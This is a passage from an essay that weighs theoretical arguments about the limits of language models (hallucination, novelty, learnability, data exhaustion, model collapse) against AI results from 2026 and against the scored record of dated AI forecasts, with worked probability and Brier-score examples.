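*Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala define a fact as a statement that could occur in the source of the training data. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A correct proof of a new theorem would also count as a hallucination, so the bound cannot show that models cannot make discoveries.

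Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim that they are unable to. They place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it meets any of three conditions:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples
- it requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the data do not contain
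- it requires information from after the end of the training data

Kimuya and colleagues tested the claim on an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. A language model wrote scripts to generate measurements, first from basic facts about the circuit and then from the full experimental procedure. The researchers compared the results with real measurements. The real data departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. The generated data matched the law to within 0.00000000000000005 ohms, which is a computer's rounding error. With the full procedure, the generated voltages also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

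The experiment is a good warning against invented data, but a physicist who wrote down measurements without measuring the circuit would also get the noise wrong. The model had to guess the outcome of an experiment, which is different from discovering something, and a single circuit is weak evidence for a limit on all language models.

The first condition is also far too broad. An image lies outside the convex hull if one of its pixels is brighter than the same pixel in every training image. In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull. Taken literally, the condition puts reading an unfamiliar handwritten digit beyond the horizon, though neural networks were doing that in the 1990s.

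Three results from 2026 are a much harder test:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
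- **The Jacobian conjecture.** This concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one set of coordinates into another. It held that if such a map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it is extremely quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.
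- **The Riemann hypothesis.** In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof, which is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

No training text contained these results, because nobody had found them. They are also part of a wider trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out.

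People posed all three problems, chose which ones to attempt, and developed the mathematics on which the solutions draw. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). That result is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with a model, and does not show that a model would have found the proof unaided.

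Saying that the models only recombined known methods is a weak defense of the novelty claim, because mathematicians do that too, and a system that could settle the Riemann hypothesis by recombination would not be very limited. If a defender decides after each success that the task must have been inside the horizon all along, the claim has no predictive value.

Two narrower versions of the argument remain. The first is that thought alone cannot supply new measurements. The resistance of a particular wire, unlike a theorem, does not follow from axioms that people had already written down. This is true, but it applies equally to people, and an AI system that can run laboratory equipment can measure the wire. The second is that models can solve important problems but cannot pose them or invent the concepts that open up a new field. The three results are not evidence either way, because people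 had posed each problem decades earlier.

Noam Chomsky made a related argument in 2023, with a clearer prediction. He regarded language models as mere pattern predictors that could learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. The evidence so far goes against this. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. The final loss was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed sentences as on ordinary English. When a rule instead placed negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even, the difference almost disappeared on one of the two data sets. They trained each model only once, but an earlier study by Julie Kallini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 learned impossible languages less well.

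### Whether anyone can learn human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues offered a proof that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as they like of how people behave in different situations. The engineer must find a program of limited size that chooses an appropriate behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. They proved that no efficient procedure can always find such a program, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

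The standard they set is low, which makes the theorem look strong. The engineer does not have to match people, only to beat chance.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof shows that learning is hard when the source of examples can be arbitrary, but human behaviour is one particular kind of source. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the tendency of real learning methods to favour some rules over others.

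Van Rooij and colleagues' proof uses no special property of human behaviour, so it would work just as well for naming objects in photographs, which networks learned to do. They could rightly answer that human behaviour is far more complicated than photographs. But the claim that this makes it unlearnable would be a conjecture about people that the theorem does not establish. Blum and Rivest's result about training small networks had the same weakness when used as a forecast.

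The word "decoy" also makes the conclusion hard to score as a forecast. If a system behaved just like a person in every test, a critic could still call it a decoy. A useful forecast must name a behaviour that no learned system will show by a certain date.

### Running out of human text

The argument from data shortage rests on estimates of when text will run out, rather than on a theorem. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024 in *Will we run out of data?*, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and articles, and partly because developers can train a model on the same text several times with little loss. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training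 sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

How soon that happens depends heavily on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, would use about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or 6% of the estimated stock. The same amount of compute would use about 180 trillion tokens at the ratio of Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is 60% of the estimated stock and more than the low end of the estimate.

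Running out of text would not necessarily stop progress. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does not need people to write out the solutions. Private documents, images and video are other sources of data. But it's unclear how far these sources can replace ordinary text in fields without automatic ways to check answers. The shortage argument is more useful to forecasters than most limit results because they can observe whether the text has run out, but nobody has yet tested whether that would slow progress.

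### Training on the output of other models

Developers could also have models write new training text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed how this can go wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 words of human text is a particular word, and a model trained on that text writes 1,000 words. There is about a 63% chance that the word appears at least once. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on this output never sees the word, and later models trained the same way can't recover it. Rare content disappears first, and the text becomes more and more uniform.

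Shumailov and colleagues further trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept 10% of the original articles in every round, quality fell only slightly.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything collected before. In linear regression the comparison is exact. Let V be the expected error of the first model, which learns from real data alone. If each generation replaces the data, it adds another V, so the error after n generations is nV. If the data accumulate, the output of one generation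 is only a small part of the pool. The noise that enters in generation i shifts the fit by 1/i as much, which adds V/i² to the squared error:

error after n generations ≤ V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, the error is 10V after 10 generations and 100V after 100. With accumulation, it is at most 1.55V after 10 generations and at most 1.64V after 100, and it never exceeds 1.65V. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly: their loss on real stories rose when the researchers replaced the data but not when they accumulated it.

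Generated text can still cause problems. The accumulating pool grows each time, so training on it takes more compute. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for regression that if a fixed share of the data is synthetic and of lower quality, collecting more of the same mixture eventually stops helping. However, these analyses assume that nobody checks the generated data. If a computer discards wrong proofs and programs that fail their tests, the remaining data contain information that the model's raw output lacked.

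Shumailov's result is a good guide to what happens if developers throw away their human text, but they have no reason to. Forecasts that the spread of AI text on the web would soon ruin new models assumed that it would replace nearly all the human text in training data, and models have kept improving since 2024.

### Contradicted, narrowed and untested

| Standing in December 2026 | Claim | What would change this |
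|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Models cannot find anything beyond their training data | An error in the 2026 mathematical results, which is very unlikely after the checks |
| Contradicted | Developers will run out of good text before 2026 | Nothing, since the date has passed |
| Narrower than advertised | Every model must hallucinate | A proof that gives an error rate for questions people ask, even when a model may abstain or look things up |
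| Narrower than advertised | Prompts cannot specify every task | A common task on which models fail for lack of information although people with the same information succeed |
| Narrower than advertised | Learning human-like behaviour is intractable | A proof that uses some known property of human behaviour |
| Narrower than advertised | Training on generated text makes models collapse | Collapse in a large model whose developers kept the human text |
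| Untested | Models cannot pose important new problems | A problem first posed by an AI system that many independent researchers take up |
| Untested | Progress will slow when human text runs out | Several years of results after developers have used most of the stock |

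## What the record of AI forecasts says about weighing theoretical arguments

Most critics of language models gave no date by which their claims should come true, so nobody can score those claims as forecasts. But since 2021, several groups have asked people for dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress. Enough of those dates have passed to show how often informed people were wrong, and whether they expected too much or too little progress.

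### Forecasts of test scores

One of the first collections is the subject of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned it in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains competition problems in mathematics, and MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tests involve recognising actions in videos and classifying small photographs that someone has altered to fool the system. The forecasts for June 2022 turned out as follows:

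| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU lay outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On altered photographs, progress was slower than they expected.

The size of the MATH error depends partly on the date the question closed. Google released Minerva that day, and that single model raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high.

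By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, but the Metaculus crowd did well on both tests. Steinhardt's own published forecast did well too. He had listed improvements that developers might make, such as larger models and better prompting, and guessed how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that newer models would also train on more data. Limit arguments tend to hold exactly these things fixed. But two tests in one year are too few to prove that his method works.

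### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022. Its tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, meaning generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting. They answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

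| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have missed them all.

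Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Their better record on AI may therefore be weak evidence that they understood it better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

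Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions favoured such rules because they concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. The forecasters were informed and departed from the trend for reasons they found convincing, but on average this did not make them more accurate. Someone who departs from a trend because of a theorem therefore probably needs an unusually good reason.

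### Panels and surveys

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's 339 experts disagreed widely, but the vast majority of their forecasts were far more modest than those of AI company heads.

So far, the panel has mostly been too slow on technical measures. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader of the post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the measurement is coarse.)

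In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than experts in 2022, now expected 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

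The largest surveys ask AI researchers, most of whom have no practice in forecasting. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that their combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers.

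Neither date can be checked yet, but one forecast from a later survey can. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge's proof with Claude came in November 2026.

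Some groups did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on the FrontierMath problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62%, against 82%). The respondents already expected rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

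Even the forecasters' success on FrontierMath depended on late news. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 below 24%, the score o3 reached in December 2024. That one result improved the forecast more than any argument about what models could or could not do.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

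In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose confidence in neural networks had recently proved justified, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists well after those five years had passed.

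*2025 in AI predictions* grades some newer forecasts. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the review rates mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did.

Forecasts of this kind often get the direction right but the date wrong. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which reviews that annual report's past forecasts, finds the same pattern among those that missed. In 2023 the report predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Nobody had done so by the deadline, but the prediction later came true. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

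Forecasters have also misjudged how society uses and responds to AI. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, respondents overestimated how much the public would care about AI by the end of 2025 and underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member expects driverless cars to spread more slowly than the average expert does, because companies have to satisfy regulators city by city. According to Todd, though, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

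Forecasters have not always underestimated progress in the technology itself, either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Their underestimates have come mainly since 2021, in forecasts about mathematics, programming, general test scores and revenue.

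### Reasoning from one big theory

The best-known evidence on how theories affect forecasts comes from politics. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

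Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, such as the power of free markets, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more helped them find support for their big idea. Simple statistical rules did at least as well as either group, much as the trend rule did in the 2022 tournament.

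A forecaster who is sure that transformers cannot reason, and who explains away each new result, resembles a hedgehog, as does one who is sure that more compute will solve everything. Tetlock's experts held broad, unprovable views about how the world works, whereas a theorem about circuits has been proved, and a fox could use it as one consideration among several. Tetlock's finding is therefore a reason to distrust any forecast that rests on a single argument, whichever way it points, but it is not evidence against using theorems in forecasts.

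### Whether limit results have misled forecasters

These tournaments, panels and surveys don't separate forecasts based on limit results from other forecasts. Their scores show that people often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but they don't show whether theory was the reason.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low forecasts argued that current language models are fundamentally unable to do such work. Some called for "entirely new architectures", and others doubted that pattern matching could lead to deep creativity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, came fourteen months after the survey.

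These arguments evidently did badly, but they were judgements about creativity rather than applications of a theorem. People with low forecasts also gave unrelated reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Someone who gave a low number because of that delay may have thought highly of the models. The institute does not report separate scores for each kind of reason, so nobody can tell how much the argument from architecture reduced the forecasts' accuracy.

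At least one forecaster has publicly withdrawn such an argument, which was specific enough for new results to refute. In 2025, Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that this was "clearly no longer the case" now that models were solving important open problems in mathematics. By then, AI systems held half of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest.

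### Turning a limit result into a probability

A theorem about an ability can be evidence about when the ability will arrive, even though it gives no date, because theorists may be more likely to prove such a theorem if the ability is far off.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability is equally likely to be near or far off. A paper then appears with a proof that seems to rule the ability out. The forecaster estimates that such a paper would appear with probability 0.9 if the ability were far off and 0.6 if it were near. In 100 such cases, a paper would appear in 45 of the 50 where the ability is far off and in 30 of the 50 where it is near. The ability is far off in 45 of those 75 cases, so the paper should raise the forecaster's probability that it is far off from 50% to only 60%.

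The answer depends mostly on the second estimate. If such a paper had only a 0.1 chance of appearing when the ability was near, the same calculation would give 90%. The six questions about limit results help in choosing this estimate. Theorists can prove worst-case results about almost any task, including ones that networks already do well, so a proof that a network fails on some contrived data set is very weak evidence either way. But a result that covers ordinary data and every usual design would seldom appear just before someone succeeds.

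Five independent papers, each with the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, would raise the belief from 50% to 88%. But five theorems about what a transformer can compute in one pass all leave out the steps a model can write out. If that omission makes one theorem irrelevant, it makes them all irrelevant, so together they should count for little more than one.

It can also help to estimate separately whether developers will change the conditions the theorem assumes. For example, a forecaster might assign a 30% chance that they keep the present method until the deadline, with a 2% chance of success if they do, based on the theorem, and a 50% chance if they change the method. The overall forecast is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 36%. Although the theorem nearly rules out success with the present method, most of the forecast depends on a guess about what developers will do.

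### What overconfidence costs

The intelligence agency's tournament used a squared-distance score called the Brier score. A simpler version leaves out the squared distance for the opposite outcome, which halves every score. In that version, a 25% forecast scores 0.75², or about 0.56, if the event happens.

Suppose a limit result persuades one forecaster to give an event a 5% chance, and a more cautious one says 25%:

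| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.0625 |

The bolder forecaster, who says 5%, gains 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.34 if it does. The 5% forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance is below 15%. A theorem that moves a belief from 50% to 60% is far too weak to justify a 5% forecast.

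By this measure, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal scored 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84. McLau's 60% for a Millennium problem in 2025 scored 0.36.

Forecasting 25% for everything is also risky. If one in ten such events happens, the 5% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.09 and the 25% forecasts have 0.11, where lower is better. If two in ten happen, the averages are 0.18 and 0.16. Which forecast scores better depends on how often limits of that kind fail, which nobody has measured.

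### Why a failed limit does not prove the trend

When a limit argument turns out to be irrelevant, the forecaster should go back to the belief they held before considering it. In the worked example, the probability that the ability is far off returns from 60% to 50%, which is still an even chance.

Forecasters should weigh trends with the same arithmetic as theorems. Suppose a smooth rise over the past three years has a probability of 0.9 if progress will continue at the same pace for another three years, and 0.7 if it is about to slow down. A forecaster who gave continued progress a 50% chance should raise that to 56% after seeing the rise. The 0.9 and 0.7 are close because growth that is about to level off can look exponential until quite late.

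Famous failures such as Vapnik's lost bet with Jackel can also make limit results look less reliable than they are. Suppose 90 of 100 forecasts based on limit results come true, but people keep discussing eight of the failures and only two of the successes. A reader who knew only those ten cases would conclude that such forecasts fail 80% of the time, when the real figure is 10%.

Hindsight makes Martin and Pittman's 1989 results look decisive. At the time, the visible benefit of extra weights was tiny, and neural networks were only one of several approaches with enthusiastic supporters. In 1982 Japan's government started a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers based on logic, and the programme ended without reaching its main goals. Someone who routinely sided with optimists against their critics would have backed it too.

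The scores since 2021 have biases of their own. They come from one period of rapidly growing investment, and many of the questions involve tests with easily checked answers, where progress has been fastest. Timing also skews the scores. If an event forecast for 2030 happens in 2026, a forecast that gave it a low chance looks bad at once, but if it hasn't happened, a forecast that gave it a high chance can't be marked wrong until 2030. Any review made before the deadlines will therefore overstate how often forecasts were too slow. This applies to the panel's 2030 forecast for programming problems and to parts of Todd's review, which came out in October 2026 and covered several forecasts for the end of that year.

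Some forecasts of fast AI progress can soon be checked. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Todd cites an estimate that events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. They moved their dates earlier largely because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

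The 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave it a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
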